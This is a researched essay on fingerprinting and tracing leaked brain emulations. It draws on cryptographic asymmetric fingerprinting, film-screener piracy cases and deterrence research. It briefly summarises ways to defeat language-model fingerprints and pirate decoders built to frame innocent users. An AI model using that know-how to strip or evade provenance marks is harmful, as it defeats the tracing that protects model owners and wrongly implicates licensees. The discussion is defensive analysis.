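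This method is weaker if the copies have similar experiences. If thirty-two laboratories run the same experiment on their flies, the copies may change in similar ways, and two copies of a deterministic program given identical inputs would not diverge at all. The examiner would have to measure how much copies held by innocent laboratories resemble one another, rather than assume they differ.

An investigator might trace a leaked human emulation by asking it where it has been. A copy that had spent six months in one laboratory would know the researchers' names and what they had it do, and might be eager to tell someone. Its answers would be useful even if the thief sold access to it from a private server and the investigator never saw the file. But the thief could stop it from answering, or restart it from an earlier save. If that save is the file as first delivered, the copy has no memories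 of the laboratory, but the provider's mark is still at full strength.

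## From a matching mark to a fair accusation

In December 2015 a pirate copy of *The Hateful Eight* appeared online before the film's release. Investigators linked it to a screener addressed to Andrew Kosove, the co-head of a production company. TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive* reported that Kosove denied receiving the disc or knowing about its delivery. Engadget's *Leaked 'Hateful Eight' DVD screener linked to Hollywood exec* (2015) reported that an office assistant had signed for it. Tracing identified one disc out of many, but it could not show who had copied it.

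### Who else could have copied the file

Suppose the mark in a leaked emulation matches the copy the provider made for laboratory 17. The laboratory's director may have sold it, but several other explanations fit equally well.

An employee may have acted alone, as in the Mistral leak. VentureBeat reported that the leaked model was watermarked, but such a mark can at best identify the customer.

A thief may have taken the file from an honest laboratory. The US Justice Department prosecuted a man who took film screeners without authorization while working on a studio lot and uploaded them. Any marks on those discs would have identified the intended recipients rather than the thief.

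A courier or contractor may have copied the file on the way. In another Justice Department case, an employee of a disc company stole films before their release. The provider can stop couriers by encrypting the file in transit, but it may have contractors of its own. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, partly because one member was a contractor for the company.

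The provider's own staff may have leaked it, since they make all the marked copies. The mark could not reveal this, as in *ZK-Trace*. Finally, someone who got hold of the provider's secret patterns may have forged laboratory 17's mark.

The laboratory's access logs might show which account read the file and when. The provider could also give each researcher a separately marked copy, but then a single laboratory would hold several copies and could combine them to hide the source.

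### How often an accusation would be wrong

Chance matches are the easiest error to control. Suppose a provider has 1,000 licensees and its method has a one-in-a-million chance of accusing any particular innocent one. The chance of accusing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Karim and colleagues set the same limit for each investigation. A provider that investigated 50 suspect files a year would have about a 5% chance of accusing an innocent licensee at some point in that year.

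Longer payloads make chance matches much rarer. *TTP-free Asymmetric Fingerprinting based on Client Side Embedding* (Bianchi and Piva, 2014) considers a 128-bit payload and an examiner who accuses only on a perfect match. By its formula, the chance of accusing any innocent person among a billion users is at most about three in 10³⁰.

No payload, however long, reduces the risk that a thief took the copy from an honest licensee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year each licensee has a one-in-1,000 chance, *d*, of leaking its copy deliberately and a one-in-2,000 chance, *t*, of losing it to a thief. If a leaked copy carries a licensee's mark, the probability of theft is

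*t*/(*t* + *d*) = 0.0005/0.0015 = 1/3

Out of 1,000 investigations, about one would name the wrong licensee because of a chance match, and about 333 would name a licensee whose copy had been stolen. A mark a thousand times more accurate would prevent the chance match, but the investigations would still name the 333 licensees who were robbed. If laboratory 17 has poor security and five times the usual risk of theft, the probability that a thief took its copy rises to 71%.

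A match therefore justifies telling a laboratory that its copy has leaked, but accusing the laboratory of leaking it requires further evidence, such as logs, messages or payments. Meerwald-Stadler leaves open whether an invisible watermark is proof at all and whether the person it identifies is liable. A contract could settle part of this in advance by making each laboratory liable for any leak of its copy, whoever took it. That would be fair only if the provider could rule out its own staff as the source of the leak.

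### Keeping the provider from seeing the marked copy

With the marks described so far, the provider can't rule out that its own staff leaked the copy. Pfitzmann and Waidner, in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (1997), call such methods symmetric. They point out that a leaked copy can't convince anyone else of who leaked it, because the provider could have made up everything in it. A dishonest provider could frame a laboratory, and a guilty laboratory could claim it had been framed.

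Cryptographers proposed a remedy in 1996 called asymmetric fingerprinting, which for an emulation would work as follows.

1. The laboratory chooses a secret and signs a statement accepting responsibility for it, without revealing it.
2. The provider and the laboratory run a joint computation. The provider puts in the emulation, and the laboratory puts in its secret.
3. The laboratory receives a copy with the secret hidden in it. The provider sees neither the secret nor the marked copy.
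4. If the copy leaks, the provider extracts the secret and shows it to a judge along with the signed statement.

The provider could not have known the secret unless the marked copy had left the laboratory. This clears the provider's staff and any courier who carried only encrypted data, but not a dishonest laboratory employee or a hacker who broke in. Pfitzmann and Waidner acknowledge that a real court would still have to consider whether someone stole the data from an honest buyer.

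In some versions the accused must also take part in the trial and produce secrets from the original purchase. Pfitzmann and Waidner note that a buyer may have forgotten the password by then, or died without passing it on. They therefore prefer designs in which any judge can check the accusation from the provider's evidence alone.

The first asymmetric designs were mostly theoretical. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi's *Coin-Based Anonymous Fingerprinting* reports that the main 1996 design relied on general-purpose cryptographic tools, and that its inventors worked out an explicit version only for cases without significant collusion. Pfitzmann and Waidner regarded their own constructions mainly as proofs that such schemes can exist.

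### Adding a mark to encrypted numbers

The buyer-seller protocol, proposed in 2001, makes the joint computation more practical. Later versions, which Bianchi and Piva describe, use a form of encryption in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum.

Suppose a connection has a strength of 500 and the laboratory's mark would raise it by 1. The laboratory encrypts the 1 with its own public key and sends it to the provider, with proof of its identity. The provider encrypts 500 with the same public key and multiplies the two encrypted numbers, which has the effect of adding the original numbers. It sends the result to the laboratory, which decrypts it and gets 501. The provider never learns whether the mark was +1 or −1, because only the laboratory can decrypt it.

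The laboratory shouldn't know its exact payload either, since knowing it could help the laboratory remove the mark. Bianchi and Piva note that the provider can randomize the payload while it is still encrypted, so that neither the provider nor the laboratory knows the final version.

A dishonest provider could also read the mark from a leaked fly emulation, add it to a human emulation, and accuse the laboratory of a much worse leak. To prevent this, the laboratory's signed statement should specify which file the mark belongs to. Pfitzmann and Waidner require that a buyer whose copy of one item has leaked can't be convicted of leaking another.

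Collusion-resistant codes are harder to use this way. A laboratory would normally have to know the provider's secret probabilities to draw its own bits for a Tardos code, but colluders who knew them could see which of their bits were most incriminating. If the provider kept the probabilities secret, it could set them all very close to 0 or 1 and guess nearly the whole payload. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme Based on Tardos Codes*, by Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, presents a protocol designed specifically for these codes.

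### The cost for a file as large as an emulation

With a common key length, each encrypted number takes up 512 bytes. The table assumes that encrypting one takes a millisecond of processor time.

| For each licensee | Fly | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Connection strengths | 25.6 million | 100 trillion |
| Size when encrypted | 13 gigabytes | 51 petabytes |
| Processor time | 7 hours | 3,200 years |

A provider of fly emulations could do this overnight. For a human emulation, 10,000 processors would need about four months per laboratory, and the laboratory would then have to decrypt the result. Packing several strengths into each encrypted number would shorten both steps. The general-purpose tools of the 1996 design would probably be even slower, because they would have to process the whole file in a joint computation.

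If the provider marked only 250,000 connections and encrypted only those in this way to save time, the laboratory would see which numbers had arrived under its own key. It could then delete those connections, one in every 400 million, probably without any noticeable effect on the emulation.

Bianchi and Piva use a faster method, in which every customer receives the same encrypted file and a slightly different table of numbers for decrypting it. Suppose the provider encrypts a strength of 500 by adding four entries from a master table, 812, −305, 94 and −221, which gives 880. Laboratory 17's table has −811.9, 304.9, −93.9 and 221.1 in those places. Adding them to 880 gives 500.2, so decryption leaves a mark of 0.2. The provider needs the slow protocol only to deliver the table, which can be much smaller than the file. In tests on 100 photographs, examiners with the originals almost always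 recovered the full 128-bit payload unless added noise had made the picture practically worthless.

A smaller table makes the mark easier to remove. If the table is 100 times smaller than the content it protects, an attacker can get an unmarked copy with errors about a tenth the size of the typical value. Bianchi and Piva consider that poor quality for a picture, but a thief might accept it in an emulation, since random changes of up to 10% barely affected the visual neurons in Liew and colleagues' fly model.

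### Forged marks and decoders that frame the innocent

Hiding the payload from the provider also protects against thieves who break into the provider's computers. With a symmetric mark, anyone who steals the list of patterns can add laboratory 17's pattern to any copy. The provider could also alter the list after a leak to incriminate a laboratory it disliked. In *ZK-Trace*, a cryptographic commitment to the list prevents such alterations.

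Identifying a copy by its own history has a similar weakness. If the provider holds samples of each laboratory's connection strengths, it can paste one laboratory's sample into another copy. An independent body should therefore keep the samples.

Pirates can also build a decoder that incriminates innocent users. Wu and Deng (2010), in *A Multi-Key Pirate Decoder Against Traitor Tracing Schemes*, give an example with ten users in which users 3 and 8 have leaked their keys. The examiner uses black-box key tracing and tests the users in order. The decoder detects the test when the two leaked keys give different results, and it tracks the examiner's progress with a counter that takes a few bytes of memory. It then works in tests 4 and 6 and fails in tests 5 and 7. The examiner sees the decoder stop working after test 4 and again after test 6, and so accuses users 4 and 6, who are innocent.

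Wu and Deng propose running the tests in random order. Restarting a software decoder before each test also resets the counter, but a pirate can make every restart slow. With a one-minute delay, the 3.7 million tests in the earlier example with 32 laboratories would take seven years instead of four hours. Wu and Deng suggest giving a software decoder a false time to shorten the wait, though they also describe how a decoder might detect this.

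Recent work on unforgeable watermarks addresses a different problem, because it marks the text a language model writes, not the model itself. Earlier schemes guaranteed only that people who knew nothing about the secret keys would almost never produce marked text by accident. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) constructs a mark that even a forger who has studied plenty of marked text can't feasibly put on text that differs greatly from what the model wrote. The mark also survives limited substitutions in the text.

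A provider could use this to authenticate what an emulation writes through an official service, so that nobody could attribute an invented confession to it. This would not trace a leak, because a thief with the file can run the emulation without the service. Even if marks in the connection strengths were equally hard to forge, a laboratory whose copy was stolen could still be falsely accused, because the stolen copy carries the laboratory's genuine mark.

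### Evidence from a hidden server

If a thief sells access to the emulation from a private server, only black-box reading is possible. The existing evidence on such cases comes from artificial neural networks. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes a typical case in which a thief modifies a stolen model and offers it online. The owner then sends it inputs that copies of the stolen model should answer one way and independently trained models another.

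Asking about private memories would easily identify the emulated person, but not whose copy had leaked, because all 32 laboratories' copies have those memories. A mark in the connection strengths would hardly help either. If the provider has confirmed in thousands of test runs that the mark doesn't noticeably change behaviour, an examiner can't expect to read it from behaviour.

Secret prompts can distinguish copies, but each use exposes one, so Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues count how many secret images an examiner needs before accusing anyone. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that thieves can defeat most existing fingerprints for language models almost every time, for example by detecting the secret prompts or suppressing the responses.

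Some methods need more than ordinary answers. *EverTracer* (2025) reads the probabilities a language model gives to each possible word, so it doesn't work on a server that returns only text. For an emulation, the equivalent would be a recording of its neurons, which a thief has no reason to provide. *FBI* (2022), which recognises models by their responses to ordinary inputs, states that no such method formally guarantees what is running inside the black box.

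### The emulated person as a witness

When investigators can observe only an emulation's behaviour, the best evidence may be its own account of where it has been. Nobody has questioned an emulated person, so what follows is inferred from human witnesses and from how software works.

A thief could erase the emulation's memories of laboratory 17 by restarting it from the delivered file. To guard against this, the provider could tell each copy, with its consent, which laboratory it was going to, and only then save the file. Unlike a planted memory, this memory would be true, and the emulation would know why it had been told.

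But the thief controls everything the emulation sees and hears. He could tell it that it had moved to laboratory 12 and have his staff use the names of that laboratory's researchers. If the emulation runs on a hidden server, he could also rewrite its answers or have a language model reply instead. An investigator should therefore ask open questions and look for details to check against a laboratory's unpublished records. If the emulation describes a failed experiment that only laboratory 17 carried out, that is much stronger evidence than if it just names the laboratory.

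An investigator who has seized the file can restart the emulation and ask it the same questions a hundred times. If the answers vary, the emulation may be guessing. But matching answers are not independent evidence, because every run starts with the same memories. If the thief deceived the emulation before the file was saved, every run will repeat the deception.

The emulation may also have reasons to lie. It might blame a laboratory that had mistreated it, or say whatever it thought would keep it running. If it is on the thief's server, the thief could punish it for answering honestly, and the investigator could not prevent that. An investigator who has the file can offer more protection but also has a disturbing amount of power. If the emulation refuses to answer, the investigator can restart it from before the refusal, with no memory of having refused, and try different approaches until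 it answers.

Before being scanned, the person could agree to the kinds of questions that investigators may ask, but each copy should still be able to refuse. Someone independent of the provider should do the questioning, keep a record of every run and treat the first refusal as final. Before the questioning starts, the investigator should tell the emulation what will happen to it afterwards, including whether it will go back to the laboratory it is being asked about.

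## Whether the prospect of being traced stops leaks

A provider that marks its copies hopes the risk of getting caught will stop licensees from leaking them. No emulation has leaked, so the evidence on whether this works comes from research on ordinary crime and from more than twenty years of film piracy.

### The leaker's calculation

In the simplest model of deterrence, a person leaks a file if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it:

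*G* > *p* × *F*

Here *G* is the gain, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance of punishment. For a marked file, *p* is the product of the success rates at each step of tracing, which was 18% in the opening example.

Suppose a buyer offers a laboratory technician $200,000 for a copy of an emulation. The technician would pay $2 million to avoid the fine, prison term and lost career that could follow. In the first case, the copy ends up on a public website, and in the second, the buyer keeps it on a private server. All the numbers in the table are invented.

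| | Public copy | Private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds the leak | 50% | 10% |
| The examiner can read the mark | 80% | 80% |
| The provider names the right person | 90% | 90% |
| Somebody imposes a penalty | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of punishment | 18% | 3.6% |
| Expected penalty | $360,000 | $72,000 |

A technician turns the offer down if they expect the copy to become public, but accepts if they trust the buyer to keep it secret. If the copy stays private, even a mark that examiners could always read would raise the expected penalty only to $90,000. The technician would then refuse only if the provider found 28% of private copies or the penalty rose to about $5.6 million.

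Investigators also catch some leakers without a mark, by following payments or reading access logs. If they identified the technician this way in a fifth of the leaks they found, the expected penalty for a public leak would be $100,000 without a mark. That is less than the buyer's offer, so in this example the expected penalty exceeds the offer only if the copy is marked.

The technician acts on a guess at these chances, since nobody outside the provider knows the real ones. A mark deters nobody if licensees have never heard of it. A provider could announce marks without adding any, which would leave the emulated mind untouched, but the bluff might stop working after the first leak and would not help find the culprit. A more honest option is to mark a random half of the copies and tell every laboratory that its copy may be marked. This halves both the number of marked minds and the chance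 that a mark exposes the leaker.

### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime suggests that doubling the penalty deters people less than doubling the chance of punishment, although the formula treats the two as equal. In the studies Nagin reviewed in *Deterrence* (2013), increases in police presence consistently deterred crime, while making long prison sentences even longer had at most a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises another of Nagin's essays, likewise describes the certainty of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than the punishment.

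A more recent review by Tyler (2024) ranks certainty first, speed second and severity last. Tyler adds that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules. Nagin is less sure about speed. In a later review, also called *Deterrence*, he points out that delaying a fine always benefits the person paying it, but somebody facing prison may rationally want to get it over with.

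The later review also gives a reason why certainty matters so much. Getting caught has informal consequences, such as other people's disapproval, which don't depend much on the length of the sentence. For a scientist these could be severe, because a laboratory may never again trust someone who leaked a person's mind, even if no court convicts them. Suppose being named would cost the technician another $500,000 in lost work, whatever the courts did. The chance of being named is 36% for a public copy and 7.2% for a private one, so the expected penalties rise to $540,000 and $108,000, and the private sale is still profitable.

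These studies are about police, prisons and ordinary offenders. Researchers with a licence and a career probably have more to lose than most offenders, so they should be easier to deter, but that is a guess. If the findings apply to leaks, a provider would do better to spend money on finding leaked copies, for instance by paying informants, than on campaigning for longer sentences.

### Where pirated films came from

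A mark can deter only the people it might expose, so it matters who leaks. In *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*, Byers, Cranor and colleagues (2003) tried to find out who leaks films. They took 312 films that had been in the American box office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003, and found pirated copies of 183 on a file-sharing network. They downloaded about 5% of each copy on average and obtained 285 playable samples.

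Viewers then looked through the samples for signs of where they came from. The researchers attributed a copy to an insider if it met any of these conditions:

- it appeared before the film reached cinemas;
- it was plainly unfinished, for example with a microphone often in shot;
- it carried a studio's text or visible watermark;
- somebody had filmed it from a cinema screen but taken the sound directly from the projector, and it appeared before the film was on sale;
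- somebody had copied it from a DVD or tape before that DVD or tape was on sale.

By this test, insiders had leaked 220 of the 285 samples, or 77%. But "insider" covered everyone who handled a film except its final customers, including critics, projectionists, factory workers and shop assistants. A mark for each recipient would catch a critic who shared a disc, but not a worker who took one from a production line of identical discs. Byers and colleagues suspected that many of the best copies came from pressing plants, distributors and shops, because a wave of leaks began about a month before the DVDs went on sale. Some of those may have come from customers whose shops sold the discs early. On the other hand, the researchers saw only a small part of each copy and may have missed signs of an insider elsewhere in it.

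They also describe how Disney closed one route by sending awards voters *25th Hour* and *Treasure Planet* on videotape, because pirates preferred discs. This delayed the leaks but did not prevent them. No copies made from the tapes turned up in the sample, but copies made from DVDs appeared 27 and 37 days before those DVDs went on sale.

Byers and colleagues nevertheless thought it best to concentrate on insiders, because they are far fewer than customers and have jobs to lose. This reasoning applies even more to a few dozen laboratories. Byers and colleagues recommended recording who was responsible for each copy at all times, as the police do with evidence. A provider of emulations would need the same record to trace a leak to a person within a laboratory.

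### What happened to the people who were traced

An unfinished version of *The Hulk* appeared online two weeks before the film's release in June 2003. The man who posted it, Kerry Gonzalez, had used software to black out the security tags in the corner of the picture, but studio officials reportedly identified the source from what was left of them. An employee of an advertising firm had passed the tape to a friend, who passed it to Gonzalez. The FBI found Gonzalez through his internet provider, and he pleaded guilty within about three weeks of the leak.

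In October 2003 Carmine Caridi, an actor and Academy member, signed a form agreeing to keep track of his screeners at all times and not let anyone copy them. Each tape opened with a twenty-second warning. According to the 2004 order of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi*, he mailed the tapes to Russell Sprague in Illinois, who copied them, and the films then appeared on the internet.

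The studios had put a new hidden mark on each tape that season. The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) reports that the marks led to Caridi, who had been sending Sprague about 60 films a year for at least three years. Agents found hundreds of screeners in Sprague's house.

Sprague pleaded guilty to one felony count for copying and distributing more than 200 screeners, but died before sentencing (U.S. Department of Justice, *Illinois Man who Distributed Illegally Copied Movies Pleads Guilty*, 2004). Caridi said he had taken no money and had thought Sprague was simply a film buff. The authorities cleared Caridi of any crime, but the Academy expelled him less than seven weeks after he signed for his tape of *The Last Samurai*. He was the first member it had expelled. He never responded to Warner Bros.'s lawsuit, and the court ordered him to pay the maximum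 of $150,000 for each of two films, plus $9,600 in legal fees.

The marks ended a supply of 60 films a year, but they hadn't deterred Caridi. He may not have known about them, since the part of his signed promise that the court quoted doesn't mention hidden marks.

His case was all over the news, so other voters had a chance to learn from it. Yet Boing Boing (2006) reported that by January 2006 people with access to screeners had put copies of *Syriana*, *Memoirs of a Geisha* and other contenders online, some with the studios' identifying text still in the picture. Studios were also using hidden watermarks by then.

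The person a watermark puts at risk can be far removed from the person who uploads the film. When *The Hateful Eight* leaked in 2015, the mark identified a disc that an office assistant had signed for at Andrew Kosove's company. Hive-CM8, the pirate group that released the film, said it got its copy "from a guy on the street", according to Fortune (2015). Van der Sar (2022) writes in *Where Are the Pirated Movie Screeners This Year?* that the group's leaks that season allegedly came from a talent agency, Innovative Artists, which Warner Bros. later sued. Hive-CM8 apologised for the trouble it had caused, but it had little reason to fear a mark that identified somebody else's disc.

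### Counting leaked Oscar films

The longest record of film leaks comes from Andy Baio, an American writer and programmer who has tracked leaks of Oscar-nominated films since 2004. His data go back to the 2003 awards. The table gives the share of each year's nominees that had leaked as screeners, and the share that pirates could get in high quality from any source. Baio and others took these figures at different points in the awards season, so small differences between years mean little.

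| Awards year | Leaked as a screener | Online in high quality from any source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 89% | – |
| 2010 | 41% | – |
| 2011 | 38% | 66% |
| 2016 | – | 97% |
| 2021 | under 10% | 100% |
| 2022 | 9% | 88% |

The first column seems to show that marking worked, and some people thought so at the time. *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* concluded that marks and prosecutions had almost certainly contributed to the decline. Baio wrote in 2012 that the studios seemed to be winning against screener leaks, but he wondered why (reported in Silicon Florist, 2012). /Film's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before* raised the same question. Voters had received screeners of 30 of the 34 nominated films that year, and the studios seemed no better at policing or intimidating voters.

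The second column suggests one possible explanation, which is that pirates need only one good copy of a film and increasingly found it elsewhere. In 2015, 44% of the nominees leaked in high quality from a source that was neither a screener nor a disc on sale, according to The Candler Blog's *Pirating the 2015 Oscars* (2015). The screenwriter John August points out in *Torrenting the Oscars 2016* that nobody bothers with a copy of a DVD if a sharper version is already online. A voter's disc may therefore stay off the internet because the voter fears being traced or because nobody wants a copy of it.

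Streaming strengthened this effect. More than half of the films nominated in 2022 premiered on a streaming service, and pirates usually get such films the same day. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*, streaming premieres and shorter waits between cinema and home release probably did much more than better protection to reduce screener leaks. The Academy's switch from discs to its own streaming platform around the same time may also have helped.

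A police operation is another possible cause. Portuguese police arrested the alleged leader of EVO, a group known for leaking screeners. TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025) notes that action against the group coincided with the apparent end of screener leaks in late 2022. The operation can't explain the whole decline, because Baio's figure had already fallen below 10% in 2021.

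The number of leaks also varies a lot from year to year. The Next Web's *Oscar-nominated ‘1917’ leaks in massive screener dump* (2020) counted 16 leaked screeners by the middle of January 2020, a year after a record low. One careless office or one busy pirate group can account for much of a season's total. Hive-CM8 alone released 15 of the films in Baio's 2016 count.

To isolate the effect of marks, a studio could tell only a random half of the voters that their copies are marked. But leaks are so rare that the experiment might not show whether the warning works. Suppose the warning halved the risk and 16 screeners leaked. The studio would expect about 11 to come from unwarned voters and 5 from warned ones. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 21% of the time even if the warning had no effect.

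Some people leak copies with visible marks. The Japanese film *Drive My Car* appeared online in December 2021 with the name of its sales company, The Match Factory, on screen throughout. It was possibly the first Oscar screener to leak after the Academy banned discs, according to TorrentFreak's *Screener of Japan’s Oscar Contender “Drive My Car” Leaks Online*. The name identified a company that may have sent the film to many people, so it posed little threat to any of them.

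Screener leaks have not quite stopped. In January 2025 a pirate group released screeners of *September 5* and *Nickel Boys* within minutes of each other. The files' labels suggest somebody downloaded them from an online source, and the notes to one credit "a friend".

### Cutting off a live stream

Broadcasters of live sport use marks to cut off leaks in progress, which doesn't depend on deterring anyone. They search for pirate streams during the match, read the mark from the picture and cancel the session of the subscriber it identifies. If the broadcaster needs five minutes to find the stream and four to read the mark, the pirate's customers lose the picture about ten minutes into a football match.

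A live match loses most of its value when it ends, so cutting off the stream prevents most of the harm even if nobody punishes the pirate. The broadcaster can also act on weaker evidence than a court would want, since a mistake means an innocent subscriber misses one match. Pirates respond by switching to another subscription, and the broadcaster has to start again, but the pirate loses an account each time.

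A provider can copy this method only if it runs the emulation on its own computers. If a laboratory resells its remote access, the provider can close the connection, which cuts off the buyer too. If the laboratory has the file, cancelling its licence does not stop leaked copies from running, however quickly the provider reads the mark.

Mistral faced this problem in January 2024, when a partner's employee leaked one of its language models. The model was watermarked, but that did not stop the employee. Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed the leak in a public post but did not say whether the employee knew about the watermark or whether it had helped to identify the partner. By then other people had downloaded the file, and punishing the employee could not undo that.

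### Who would leak an emulation

A researcher who leaves a drive on a train didn't choose to leak it, so the prospect of punishment has no direct effect. A mark could still make the laboratory's director more careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing its licence would cost a laboratory $5 million, and that the provider would trace a leak to it 36% of the time. Precautions that cut the yearly chance of an accidental leak from 2% to 1% would be worth $18,000 a year to the laboratory. That would pay for a good safe but not for a security guard. The provider should therefore require precautions in the contract, since the prospect of being traced won't lead the laboratory to spend enough on them.

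The formula best describes a technician who sells a copy, and marks should deter such a sale reasonably well if the copy is likely to surface. But the seller and the buyer both want secrecy, and a buyer who wants the emulation for private experiments can also offer more money. In the earlier example, $400,000 would have made even the public leak worthwhile.

Other leakers would not want money. Somebody might copy an emulation because they believed the laboratory was torturing it, or that nobody should own a mind. Such a person may expect to get caught and may even want a trial, as some whistleblowers do. Marks do little to deter such people and can also do harm. If a laboratory really is mistreating an emulation, the file may be the best evidence, and an employee who is afraid of being traced may keep quiet. The provider could reduce both problems by letting staff report abuse to an independent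 body that can inspect the emulation where it runs. Staff would then have less reason to take the file.

If a burglar or hacker steals an emulation, its mark leads to the laboratory that was robbed. Portuguese police accused the EVO suspects of breaking into their victims' servers, according to Advanced Television's *Portugal* (2023). Someone who steals an emulation that way knows where the mark will lead and may count on the confusion. The provider can still use tracing to learn whose security failed, and laboratories that expect this may protect their copies better. The thief has to worry about server logs and payments, but these would be just as dangerous without a mark.

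A foreign intelligence service has the least to fear from being traced. It would keep its copy secret, and it could protect its own officers from arrest and spend years removing the mark. Its weak point is the insider it recruits, whom the local police can usually reach. But even a real chance of prison doesn't stop every insider. Byers and colleagues mention Robert Hanssen, who passed large amounts of secret material to Russia while working for the FBI, despite its strong precautions against such leaks.

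### When one leak is enough

Film studios benefit even if marks deter only some leakers. If marks persuade half of the leaking voters to stop, and the pirates have no other source, half of the films stay offline. A provider that shares one emulation with 32 laboratories may benefit less from partial deterrence, because one leak can spread the emulation as widely as ten.

Suppose each laboratory has a 1% chance of leaking in any year. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does is

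1 − 0.99³²⁰ ≈ 96%

If marks halved the yearly risk, that chance would fall to 80%. That would still help, since a leak would come later on average and fewer people might end up with copies. But if the provider also licensed the emulation to only eight laboratories, the chance would fall to 33%. Cutting the number of copies would do more than marking them, without changing the emulated mind. Byers and colleagues similarly suggested sending out fewer Oscar screeners.

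Marks look more useful if the provider has many emulations or regularly releases new versions. A laboratory that leaks one person's emulation will probably never get another, much as Caridi did not receive the next season's films after the Academy expelled him. This most benefits people whose emulations the provider has not yet handed out, but it does not help the person whose emulation was leaked.

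Severe penalties can even make that person's position worse. A laboratory that expects to lose its licence over any leak carrying its mark has a reason to hide a break-in, which gives the thief more time to make copies. A leaker who faces the maximum sentence regardless has no reason to say who bought the file. The provider could therefore promise lighter treatment to laboratories that report a theft within a day, and prosecutors could offer the leaker a shorter sentence for naming the buyers. With those names, the police would at least know where to look for the machines running the copies.
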